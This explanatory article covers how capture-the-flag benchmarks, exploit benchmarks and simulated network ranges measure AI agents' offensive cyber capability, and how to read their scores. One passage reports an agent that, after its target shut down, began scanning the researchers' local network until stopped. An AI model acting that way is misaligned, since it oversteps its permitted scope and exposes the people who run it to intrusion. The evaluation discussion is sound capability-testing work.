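# Designing capture-the-flag benchmarks for AI cyber capability

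## What a capture-the-flag benchmark is and what it is asked to show

Capture the flag (CTF) is a computer security contest in which competitors prove success by obtaining a secret string of text, called the flag. The organisers hide the flag in a program, an encrypted file or a server, where competitors can normally reach it only by finding and using a security weakness. The name comes from the outdoor game. *CTF Events* (Janse van Rensburg and Baker, 2021), a survey for the European Union's cybersecurity agency ENISA, dates the contest at the DEF CON security conference to 1996. CTF contests now take place throughout the year.

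A capture-the-flag benchmark gives tasks of this kind to an AI agent, meaning a language model connected to software that lets it run commands on a computer and read the results. The agent's score is the share of flags it obtains. Companies and governments use that score as evidence of how much harm or useful security work the agent could do. Whether the score is good evidence of this depends on what the tasks contain.

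### The flag and the check

Flags usually follow a published pattern, such as the contest's name followed by text in curly brackets, so that competitors can recognise them. A program compares the submitted string with the stored answer, which removes the need for judges. Nobody can guess a flag whose text is a long run of random characters, but Janse van Rensburg and Baker warn that if the text is a pun on the challenge's theme, a competitor may be able to recover half the flag and infer the rest.

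The automatic check is a large part of the appeal for evaluators. In *NYU CTF Bench*, Shao, Jancheska and colleagues (2024) call it a valuable property for a benchmark, and add that these tasks require a model to act over many steps rather than just give an answer, as in a multiple-choice exam. They also note that developers could train a model on the same signal by letting it attempt challenges repeatedly and rewarding success.

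*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes checks written in code as fast, inexpensive and reproducible but brittle, since they can reject a valid answer in an unexpected form. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the safety report that accompanies the model), Anthropic disclosed similar grading errors in its own earlier figures on one CTF benchmark, where successful submissions had been marked as wrong.

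Even a correct check shows only that the agent obtained the flag string. The agent scores the same point whether it carried out a careful attack, made a lucky guess, remembered a solution or benefited from a fault in the test's set-up.

### What one task contains

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 40 tasks from four professional-level contests. Each task consists of a description, a set of starting files and an evaluator. In the paper's worked example, MOTP, the task involves a website that asks for several one-time passwords at login.

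The agent receives a task description, which names the server where it must capture the flag and lists the files it has. The files are a copy of the website's code, which the agent can read, run and alter. The target server runs the same code, but the agent can reach it only over the network. The only difference between the two copies is that the agent's holds a dummy flag and the server's holds the real one, so the agent can't get the real flag just by reading the code. It has to find two flaws, combine them, and make the attack work on the live server. The evaluator awards 1 if the agent submits the correct flag or the flag appears in the output of its commands, and 0 otherwise.

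The agent works on the task in a loop. The model reads its memory and writes a response containing a command, the environment runs the command, and the output is added to memory for the next step. In the basic Cybench agent, memory holds only the opening instructions and the last three exchanges. The loop ends when the agent submits an answer or reaches the step limit, which was 15 in the main experiments.

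A score of 0 or 1 doesn't show partial progress, so Zhang and colleagues also split each task into subtasks with their own questions and answers. MOTP has five, ending with the flag. In one run, GPT-4o answered four of them correctly, including the last, for a subtask score of 4/5. The questions also act as hints, so the benchmark records guided and unguided results separately. With guidance, GPT-4o's share of flags captured rose from 12.5% to 17.5%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 17.5% to 15%.

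A score of zero can mean that the agent couldn't solve the task or that the task is broken. Cybench guards against broken tasks with a solution script for each one, which its maintainers run automatically to confirm that the task still works. Shao and colleagues checked their challenges by hand and had validated 200 of an initial 568 when they published.

### Harness, token budget and trace

The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Anthropic's guide notes that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the model and the harness together. On Cybench, for example, scores changed when Zhang and colleagues replaced their standard harness with one offering a fuller terminal and took the best of three attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 17.5% to 20%, a gain of one task out of 40, and GPT-4o fell from 17.5% to 10%, a loss of three tasks.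 Changes of this size are enough to reorder a ranking.

A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one, and the token budget is the most text a model may read and write in one attempt. It limits effort much as a time limit does in a human contest. A low budget can make a model look weaker than it is. External testers of Claude Mythos Preview found that its performance was still improving at the limit they had set, so Anthropic describes their results as a lower bound.

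A trace, which some publications call a transcript, is the full record of what an agent wrote, ran and saw during an attempt. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, most often reports average pass rates. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* cautions that such averages can hide important nuances. This is a reason to read traces as well, since only a trace can show whether an agent succeeded through a careful attack or a lucky guess.

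### Repeated attempts and pass@k

The same agent may solve a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday, because language models choose their words partly at random. Evaluators therefore run several attempts and often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

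pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If an agent has a 30% chance (p = 0.3) of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in three attempts is 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657, or about 66%. With twelve attempts, the chance rises to 1 − 0.7¹², or about 99%.

The formula applies to one task at a time. An agent that always solves 30% of a benchmark's tasks and never solves the rest also averages 30%, but it will stay at 30% after twelve attempts or a thousand. A reader who sees only the average cannot tell this agent from the one in the previous paragraph.

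Published scores differ in k, the number of attempts allowed per challenge, and papers don't always emphasize this. Shao and colleagues counted a challenge as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeded. Under that rule, an agent with a 10% chance of success per attempt would score about 41%. The main Cybench results are based on a single attempt per challenge.

Anthropic's guide pairs pass@k with a stricter measure, pass^k, which is the chance that all k attempts succeed. Under the same assumption, pass^k equals p^k, so an agent that succeeds 75% of the time succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time. Pass@k suits an attacker who can fail without penalty, while pass^k suits someone who needs the agent to work every time.

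### Four formats

The jeopardy format is the most common in human contests. Competitors work on separate puzzles, each with its own flag, and teams cannot interfere with one another's servers. The usual categories are cryptography, forensics, web security, reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does), exploitation of vulnerable programs, and miscellaneous puzzles. NYU CTF Bench and Cybench use this format.

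A cyber range is a simulated network of many machines on which an agent carries out a multi-step attack or defense. An attacker has to move from machine to machine until it achieves a defined goal, such as stealing protected data or disrupting equipment, and each step depends on earlier ones.

In attack-and-defense contests, each team runs the same services. Each team attacks the other's copies while repairing its own, and collects points at regular intervals, such as every minute. The rules typically require the services to stay available, because a team could otherwise protect a vulnerable service by switching it off. An automatic test called an availability check enforces this rule.

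In a king-of-the-hill contest, all teams compete for one shared target. The university wiki entry *Capture the flag* describes teams fighting for control of a central server, with scores that depend on how long each team holds it. Janse van Rensburg and Baker use the term attack-defence more broadly, for any contest in which teams take and keep hosts, including hosts that nobody owned at the start. Below, attack-defence means that each team has its own services, and king of the hill means that all teams compete for the same one.

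More realistic formats have drawbacks. ENISA recommends the jeopardy format for non-professionals because it is accessible and cheaper to deploy, and attack-and-defense for professional training because it resembles a wargame. In contests between opponents, a much stronger team can also seize the servers early and lock everyone else out, after which the contest yields little information about the remaining teams.

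### From the first public sets to saturation

In 2016, before language models competed in this field, the US defense research agency DARPA staged its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which automated systems found and patched software flaws in real time. An early benchmark for language models, InterCode-CTF, consists of 100 problems from a contest for high school students. The benchmark's authors took an average of 3.5 minutes to solve each problem.

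The larger public benchmarks came out in 2024. NYU CTF Bench drew its 200 challenges from CSAW, a student-run contest at New York University. GPT-4 did best overall but solved fewer than 10% of the challenges in every category, and two open models, Mixtral and LLaMA, solved none. Claude 3 beat the median human team in the 2022 final, by 1,500 points to 1,321, but scored nothing in the 2023 events. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that the 2023 events took place after the model's training data ended, which raises the possibility that the data contained solutions to the 2022 challenges, a problem known as contamination.

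Cybench introduced newer and harder tasks, and measured each task's difficulty by the time the fastest human team needed to solve it in the original contest. These times ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. The best model captured 17.5% of the flags, and no agent working without hints solved a task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes.

That headroom lasted less than two years. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had saturated Cybench, meaning it had solved every task it was given, so Anthropic no longer considered the benchmark informative about the strongest models.

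### Who relies on the scores

Developers use cyber tests when they decide whether, and to whom, to release a model. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners because of its cyber abilities. OpenAI uses the thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways a model can reach the Critical threshold. One is to find and develop, without human help, working zero-day exploits (attacks through flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about) of every degree of severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems". The other is to invent a new attack strategy and carry it out from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

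OpenAI first published the framework in December 2023, and Astra is the first model it has placed at the Critical level. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra and paused internal activities involving the model if they did not meet stricter security controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, concluded that the model met the threshold and disclosed delays to parts of its development and release. OpenAI released Astra two days later with strengthened protections, as its *Safety overview* (2026) describes.

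Benchmarks supplied only part of the evidence on whether Astra met the threshold. The threshold refers to hardened systems in the real world, so a perfect score on prepared exercises could not have settled the question. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to develop exploits from known vulnerabilities, but OpenAI worried about contamination and built a second set from 20 more recent flaws. OpenAI also had experts direct Astra at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, where it found unknown vulnerabilities and turned them into working attacks.

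Government institutes such as AISI test models independently of their developers, and US agencies had until August 1, 2026 to set up a classified benchmarking process. Security teams want to know what attackers can do with these models. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, reported that saturated benchmarks had left regulators and security teams "half-blind". Buyers also use tests when adopting new models. Anthropic's guide says that teams with their own evaluations can adopt a new model in days, while teams without them face weeks of testing.

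### Puzzles, defended networks and defense

These readers want answers to different questions, and a single score will not answer them all. A jeopardy result supports the claim that an agent can solve a particular kind of puzzle with a particular budget and harness. The puzzles test real skills, and Zhang and colleagues argue that carefully chosen tasks are effective proxies for real hacking. But the agent is told that a weakness exists, and no defenders are trying to detect the attack.

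Showing that an agent can break into a defended network requires a test with many machines and with defenders who notice and respond. Undefended ranges test only part of this. External testers saw Claude Mythos Preview complete a simulated attack on a corporate network, but Anthropic limited the conclusion to small enterprise networks with weak security. AISI likewise declined to extend its own range results to well-defended systems.

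Defense needs a separate test. Finding a flaw helps both attackers and defenders, but a defender must also repair it without breaking the service, and before someone else gets in. Repeated attempts also favor the attacker. A defender that has a 70% chance of stopping each independent attempt will stop all of twelve attempts less than 2% of the time.

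## Tests that end with one capture

A benchmark that measures only attack skill does not need a defender. The simplest such design is one-time capture, in which the target does not change or respond and scoring ends when the agent obtains the flag. Jeopardy puzzles and single-exploit tasks both work this way. In a single-exploit task, the agent receives a real program with a known vulnerability and must produce an exploit, which is an input or program that uses the vulnerability to carry out an attack.

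### What speaks for the format and what it leaves out

Small sets are cheap to run. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on ten challenges, at about $70 per sweep. Exploit tasks on large programs cost far more. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, May 2026), which has 898 such tasks, estimates an average of about $35 per task for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, or roughly $31,000 for the whole set.

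The tasks are also repeatable. Because there is no opponent, a model tested in June faces the same problem as one tested in January, as long as the surrounding software stays the same. Older benchmarks had become hard to rebuild as their components changed, so *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), a set of browser-engine tasks, fixed the operating system, packages and source code to their original dates.

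Designers can sort separate tasks by the skill each requires. AISI groups its CTF tasks by difficulty and reports a model's average success rate at each level, so readers can see where a model starts to fail. Isolated targets also keep attacks away from real systems, if the isolation works. After the target shut down in one of Al-Kaswan and colleagues' runs, the agent began scanning the researchers' local network and continued until they stopped it.

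Tests this simple never require the agent to do several things that matter in a real intrusion. Al-Kaswan and colleagues list stealth, persistence (keeping access after breaking in), movement between machines and interaction with defenders. In ExploitGym, the agent can reset its target to a clean state, so it loses only time if an attack crashes the program. On a live network, the same crash might alert someone. ExploitBench includes the developers' repair in the task materials, so the agent has nothing to fix. *CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026) labelled 40 web challenges from existing contests and collections by the stages of attack they involve, and only two involved persistence.

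### How fast the fixed sets saturated

Developers have moved away from these tests since Claude Mythos Preview saturated Cybench in April 2026. OpenAI retired its internal CTF set and a second benchmark, CVE-Bench, in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) because both had become saturated. Anthropic reported five cyber evaluations for Claude Opus 5, none of which was Cybench.

Saturated tests can hide differences between models. The research group Epoch AI found that scores were near the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Claude Mythos Preview, which made it hard to see that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. The gap was visible on ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

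ExploitBench then reached its own ceiling in under four months. Lee and Brumley built its 41 tasks from known bugs in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The agent receives the source code, a short description of the bug and the patch that fixed it. It has up to 300 turns, each with one round of model thinking and one tool use. Lee and Brumley capped turns because a limit on cost or time would penalize models with expensive or slow providers.

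Instead of a single flag, ExploitBench checks for 16 capabilities in five tiers:

- reaching the faulty code
- triggering the bug
- controlling memory inside V8's sandbox, a barrier that confines the damage
- reaching memory outside the sandbox
- taking control of the program and running code of the attacker's choice.

In May 2026, the eight publicly available models that Lee and Brumley tested usually reached the faulty code and often triggered a crash. Of these, only GPT-5.5 got past the sandbox, on one bug. Mythos Preview, which was not public, ran code of its choice on 18 of the 41 bugs.

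By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of that model, listed scores of 100% for Astra, 78.5% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and 70% for Claude Opus 5. These percentages are not shares of bugs exploited. For each bug, OpenAI pools five attempts. If any of them achieves code execution, the bug earns full credit. Otherwise it earns the number of different capabilities shown, divided by 16. The benchmark score is the average over all 41 bugs:

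score = (1/41) × Σ (credit for bug i), where credit is 1 with code execution and (capabilities shown)/16 without it

A model that showed 12 capabilities on every bug and never achieved code execution would therefore score 75%. Readers can't tell from Sol's 78.5% how many bugs it fully exploited. Astra scored 100%, so it achieved code execution on every task in at least one of five attempts, but not necessarily through the bug the task supplied. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the 2023 vulnerability it was given, recalled a different one from 2024 and used that instead. OpenAI gave this as an example of how exposure to old vulnerabilities may have inflated the score.

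OpenAI rebuilt the benchmark from 20 vulnerabilities disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. On that version, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol scored 5.5%. The 300-turn limit lowered Sol's score, and Sol reached 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits.

Contamination cannot account for the whole drop from 100% to 39%, because OpenAI also changed the test. The newer version gives no credit for intermediate steps, and its targets include official Chrome releases as well as V8 alone. Some of its bugs may not allow code execution, so the highest possible score may be below 100%. Comparing the two models on the newer set is more informative. Astra scored more than three times Sol's better figure on bugs that neither could have memorized from the original benchmark. It also found and used two previously unreported vulnerabilities.

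Tests that end with one capture can still separate strong models if the tasks are new and hard enough. OpenAI's Sandbox Bench consists of 22 CTF-style challenges, each with a protected flag, and all but one of the vulnerabilities were previously unknown. Astra solved 10 and Sol solved one. Keeping tasks private is not enough by itself to separate strong models. In SRE-Bench, models work out what compiled programs do, and the 19 programs were developed privately to avoid contamination. In the first OpenAI system card to use it, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four.

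### ExploitGym

Wang and colleagues drew ExploitGym's 898 tasks from real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary applications and libraries, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. For each task, the agent receives the source code, the compiled program, a description of the vulnerability and an input that triggers it. By default it does not receive the patch. It must turn the triggering input into an exploit that runs code with privileges an attacker should not have.

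The agent can experiment on a local copy, but the flag exists only on a separate target. The environment generates a fresh flag for each target, so the agent cannot recall it from training. Capturing the flag proves unauthorized code execution, but it counts as success only if a second AI agent reads the trace and decides that the exploit used the vulnerability supplied with the task.

Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, of which 157 counted under this second condition, and GPT-5.5 captured 210, of which 120 counted. The condition widened the gap between them from 16 flags to 37. In most of the rejected cases that Wang and colleagues inspected, the agent had noticed a more useful flaw near the intended one and switched to it. They regard this as an important sign of capability, but prefer the stricter measure because it compares agents on the same problem. The raw flag count is more relevant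 for someone asking whether an agent can break into a program by any route.

A judge that is a language model needs checking too. Wang and colleagues compared two judges' verdicts with expert labels on 58 successful attacks. One judge matched the experts on all 58 and the other on 56.

The totals of 157 and 120 come from runs with a two-hour limit and standard defenses switched off. The researchers then switched the defenses on and reran each model on the tasks it had solved. Mythos Preview's total fell from 157 to 45, GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21 and GPT-5.4's from 54 to 3. The four other models solved none. A score reported without its defense settings could therefore overstate by several times what an agent can do against normally protected software.

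The strongest model benefited most from extra time. In a run with a six-hour limit, Mythos Preview's total kept rising and reached 204, while Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, levelled off at about 15 within half an hour.

OpenAI uses a later, 869-task version of ExploitGym that keeps the environment offline throughout each run. In its September 2026 results, Astra solved 42.4% of the tasks, Claude Mythos 5.1 30.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 30.3% and Claude Opus 5 22.0%. OpenAI removed the six-hour limit for its own two models but said this made little difference. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialized security model, scored 39.5% in June, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*.

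These scores leave room for improvement, but nobody knows how much, because Wang and colleagues do not have a working exploit for every task and some of the vulnerabilities may be impossible to exploit. All the agents in their experiments together solved 239 tasks. Astra later solved 42.4%, or about 368, so the earlier total was well short of the number that can be solved.

### Credit for partial progress

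ExploitGym gives no credit to an agent that gains control of a program's memory but does not run code. Wang and colleagues list this as a limitation. Several other benchmarks are designed to record how far an agent got.

Cybench's subtasks are the most direct way to give partial credit. They can distinguish between two agents that both miss the flag, but their questions also act as hints, so the partial score comes from an easier test than the original.

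ExploitBench uses a program, rather than intermediate questions, to check each capability. The program often places a random value in memory and tests whether the agent's code can retrieve it. The agent still gets some guidance, because it receives documentation for these checks and can submit its work to them any number of times.

Using these tiers, Lee and Brumley found that the difficult step for the public models of May 2026 was getting from a crash to reliable control of memory outside the sandbox. A benchmark that counted crashes as success would have made the models look capable of exploiting V8, while nearly all of them would have scored zero if only code execution counted. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (November 2026), a paper on long exploitation tasks, used the same tiers and separately reported the share of runs that reached either of the top two.

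DeepRed, a benchmark by Al-Kaswan and colleagues, gives an agent a computer with standard attack tools and connects it to a vulnerable virtual machine. The agent has up to 60 steps to gain full administrator (root) access and obtain the root flag. The researchers took intermediate checkpoints from public write-ups of the challenges. These include identifying a service, recovering a password and gaining a first foothold on the machine. Each checkpoint is worth the same amount, and the agent can use any tool to reach it.

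SysAdmin, one of the ten challenges, shows how this works. An agent has to run code through a website and then raise its privileges to root. Suppose, for illustration, that the checkpoints are:

1. identify the web service
2. run code through it
3. obtain a command line as an ordinary user
4. find the weakness that allows higher privileges
5. gain root access.

Agent A identifies the service and then repeats a failing command until its steps run out. Agent B gets a command line, but spends the rest of the run looking for the flag without trying to raise its privileges. Al-Kaswan and colleagues observed both kinds of failure. Neither agent captures a flag, so both have a solve rate of zero. Agent A's checkpoint score is 1/5 (20%) and agent B's is 3/5 (60%).

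In preliminary tests, no agent captured the root flag on any of the ten challenges, so the solve rate could not have ranked them. In the main experiment, average checkpoint completion ranged from 5% for Nemotron-3 Nano to 35% for GPT-5.1 Codex Max. In the traces, agents made most of their progress in the first 20 steps and then tended to get lost. They did better on familiar web attacks than on challenges that required an unusual discovery.

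Small differences in these scores mean less, because the published ranges can overlap, as they do for the four models that scored between 20% and 22%. A price limit excluded the most expensive models, so 35% is not a measure of what the best agents of the time could do.

People could grade the traces, but each one took them up to an hour even after practice. Al-Kaswan and colleagues automated the work with two language models, one to summarize the trace and another to decide which checkpoints the agent had passed. To test this method, they had people label 60 traces, with two of four raters assigned to each, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

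κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of labels on which two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two raters agree on 90% of labels and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.8. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative kappa means less agreement than chance.

The human raters' agreement with one another averaged a kappa of 0.78. The best pair of summarizer and judge models reached 0.72 with the humans, though this is probably slightly too high because it is the best of twelve combinations tried on the same labels. The choice of summarizer mattered a great deal. With Grok 4.1 Fast as the summarizer, kappa was negative whichever model was the judge. A poor summary can leave out evidence that the judge needs.

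Checkpoints from write-ups may also give too little credit to an agent that takes a different route to the flag, since a write-up usually describes only one. Al-Kaswan and colleagues saw no such case in the traces they graded by hand, but their challenges were fairly easy and each had a single solution path. Harder targets would need a separate set of checkpoints for each route.

### Many targets at once

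In tests that give partial credit, the agent still knows which target to attack. CTFExplorer instead runs 40 vulnerable web services in one environment, and the agent has to find them, work out which ones it can exploit and decide when to give up on one. Rani and colleagues count wrong flags as well as correct ones, and report how many targets each agent explored within its budget.

| Model | Flags submitted | Correct | Wrong | Targets explored |
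|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13 | 11 | 2 | 40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | 8 | 0 | 40 |
| GPT 5.2 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 29 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 40 |

Precision is the share of submitted flags that are correct, and recall is the share of all 40 flags that the agent obtains. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest recall, at 27.5%, with a precision of 84.6%. DeepSeek V4 Pro submitted no incorrect flags but had a recall of only 20%. A plain solve rate measures only recall, but precision also matters to a security team that has to investigate every vulnerability an agent reports.

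GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 each obtained seven correct flags, a solve rate of 17.5%. GPT 5.2 explored all 40 targets and submitted no wrong flags. Claude Opus 4.5 explored fewer targets and solved 22.6% of them, but submitted one wrong flag. These differences are weak grounds for preferring either model because each obtained so few flags. A single wrong flag would have lowered GPT 5.2's precision from 100% to 87.5%.

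The harness also affects what CTFExplorer measures. Rani and colleagues' own harness scans for services, queues every one it finds and assigns teams of agents to them in turn. It abandons a target after a set number of attempts without a significant finding. Because the harness determines much of where effort is spent, a test of the model's own judgment would have to leave more of those decisions to the model.

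## Multi-step attacks on simulated networks

The 40 web services in CTFExplorer are separate challenges, so breaking into one doesn't help an agent break into another. A cyber range links its machines, so the agent has to follow a long plan, recover from dead ends and use what it found hours earlier.

### How designers build a range

Most CTF tasks run in a few containers, which are lightweight isolated environments. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, pointed out that these containers can usually all reach one another, so a quick scan reveals the whole layout. AISI instead builds its ranges from full virtual machines, which can run Windows as well as Linux. Firewalls divide these machines into separate parts of the network, so the agent has to explore to find out what is there.

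A realistic range also needs red herrings (machines that lead nowhere) and clues that make sense across the whole network, such as a document on one machine that describes the systems on another. Ghanem doubts that tools that assemble ranges automatically can produce this coherence, so AISI designs its ranges as a whole. The final check can also test whether the agent got data out of the network or changed how a piece of simulated industrial equipment behaves, not just whether it found a hidden string.

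All this takes scarce skills, and Ghanem suspects that good ranges are rare partly because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks. Ranges made for training people are easier to find, but they often limit the trainee's choices in order to demonstrate a single weakness.

When Ghanem spoke in February 2025, attackers in AISI's ranges started with initial access to the network. Fully solving such a range shows that an agent can take over a network from the inside, but not that it could have gained that access itself.

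### Steps, milestones and full completions

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. The network has about 20 machines on four subnets, according to the technology news site The Decoder, and the agent starts with no login credentials. AISI's chart of the results marks nine milestones, which The Decoder lists as running from reconnaissance (M1) to full network takeover (M9).

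AISI reports the average number of steps completed and the number of runs that reached the end. These can tell very different stories, because small failures add up over a long chain. Suppose that an agent gets past each step with the same probability p, independently of the others. Then

chance of completing all 32 steps = p^32

In a 32-step attack, an agent with a 90% chance of success at each step would finish about 3% of its runs, compared with 27% at 96% and 72% at 99%. These figures only illustrate the effect, since real steps differ in difficulty and an agent can retry them, but they show how a modest gain in reliability can turn a model that almost never finishes into one that usually does. Evaluators can see such a change coming earlier if they track the average number of steps completed rather than only the number of full completions.

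Steps also differ in how long they take. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* estimates that a human expert would need 14 hours for The Last Ones. The best run in that study completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but those steps would take the expert only about 6 of the 14 hours (43%). That is an average of about 16 minutes for each completed step and about 48 minutes for each of the remaining ten.

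The human times are also uncertain. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates 20 hours for the same 32-step range. The higher estimate is 43% above the lower one, so anyone who converts a result on The Last Ones into hours of human work should say which estimate they used.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, the oldest model, completed an average of 1.7 steps on The Last Ones, while Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8. AISI also ran the models on Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run got past the third.

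Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. Performance rose log-linearly with the budget, which means that each tenfold increase in tokens added roughly the same number of steps:

average steps ≈ a + b × log₁₀(tokens)

Here a and b are constants for each model. AISI later reported an average of 16 steps for Opus 4.6 at 100 million tokens, which puts b at about 6. If the line continued, Opus 4.6 would need around a billion tokens to average 22 steps.

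AISI found no plateau across the token budgets it tested, and the extra steps required no technical skill from the person running the model. An attacker with more money could let the model run for longer. A score on a cyber range therefore means little unless the token budget is reported with it.

In April 2026, AISI reported the first full solve of The Last Ones. Claude Mythos Preview completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens, and averaged 22 steps. The three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed across all ten attempts, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. That is slightly above the average of 16 for Opus 4.6, which never finished the range.

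The comparison with other models is uneven because AISI tested some of them less. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 also had ten runs at the full budget. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex had five each, and AISI tested GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 only up to 10 million tokens.

Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower in April. AISI cautioned that this did not show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck in the office-computing part of the range and never reached the industrial equipment. Chained tests generally have this limitation, since a model that gets stuck at an early step isn't tested on the skills needed for later ones.

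A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. It solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and became the first model to complete Cooling Tower, the industrial range, which it solved in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Epoch AI attributed some of the disagreement over whether Mythos Preview was ahead of GPT-5.5 to some testers having used the earlier, weaker version.

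Ten attempts per model on this range alone are too few to show that one model is more capable. If two models were equally capable and nine of their twenty runs succeeded, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as six to three about 37% of the time. More runs would help, but each one can use 100 million tokens. AISI caps models at 2.5 million tokens on its separate CTF-style tasks to keep results comparable over time, and accepts that this understates what they can do.

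### A range with no planted route

The designers of The Last Ones arranged its weaknesses so that each leads to the next, and an agent that finds them in order reaches the end. This guarantees that the range can be solved. It also lets the designers list the steps in advance, estimate how long each would take a person, and give credit for partial progress. The drawback is that real networks have no such planned route.

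AISI built its hardest range, Zero Energy, without a planted attack route. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) says the aim was to test whether models can find and exploit an attack path on their own in a network that had been through threat modelling (a systematic study of how someone might attack it) and a security design review. The range represents the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and it took five months to design, build and secure. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

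AISI expected the range to last for some time, but two models solved it on its first use. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that both succeeded in every completed run.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time per solve | Median cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
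| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The headline figure of 5 hours 18 minutes, at an estimated cost of $50, comes from GPT-6.2 Astra's best run and is about a third of its median time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that people spent five months building the network, not attacking it, which contradicts the popular claim that the model did in five hours what had taken people five months. Nobody has published how long human experts would need to attack the network.

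When the designers of a simulated network haven't planted a route through it, a score of zero is hard to interpret because there may be no route. The two Astra models showed that this network had one, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is some evidence about Sol's capability. AISI acknowledges that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

The evidence for discovery is also stronger here than on The Last Ones. AISI observed both Astra models forming hypotheses, testing them and building or repairing their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. An agent that only matched known techniques to known weaknesses would have been less likely to succeed, because nobody had planted such weaknesses for it to find.

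Both Astra models solved every Zero Energy run they finished, so completions can't be used to rank them. But GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve was almost three times as fast as its predecessor's and cost 61% less. A perfect record over 12 runs also doesn't prove perfect reliability, since an agent with a true success rate of 78% would still have about a 5% chance of solving all 12.

### What the Zero Energy result covers

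AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results show what the models can do. Users of the public versions would face refusals and monitoring that AISI's testers did not.

The range had automated security controls, but no security team watched the network or responded to the attack. Thesis9 notes that the test therefore does not show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause real damage on a live network. The median run lasted 15 hours, which would give a real security team a long time to notice the attack.

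A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but in effect they began with a foothold in the network. The 23 successful runs are therefore little evidence of whether the models could have got in from outside.

Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search. The models never had internet access, so unlike a real attacker, they could not look up documentation or download tools.

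AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". A model that solves the range can do at least that much, but if it solves every run, the results don't show where its limit lies. AISI thinks the models' abilities probably go further. However, the floor applies only under the test's conditions. Success rates could be lower against a company whose security staff respond to alerts, or for an attacker who starts outside the network.

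The next version of Zero Energy will test the two starting positions separately. Let e be the chance that an agent gets in from outside and t the chance that it takes over the network once inside. Then

chance of success from outside = e × t

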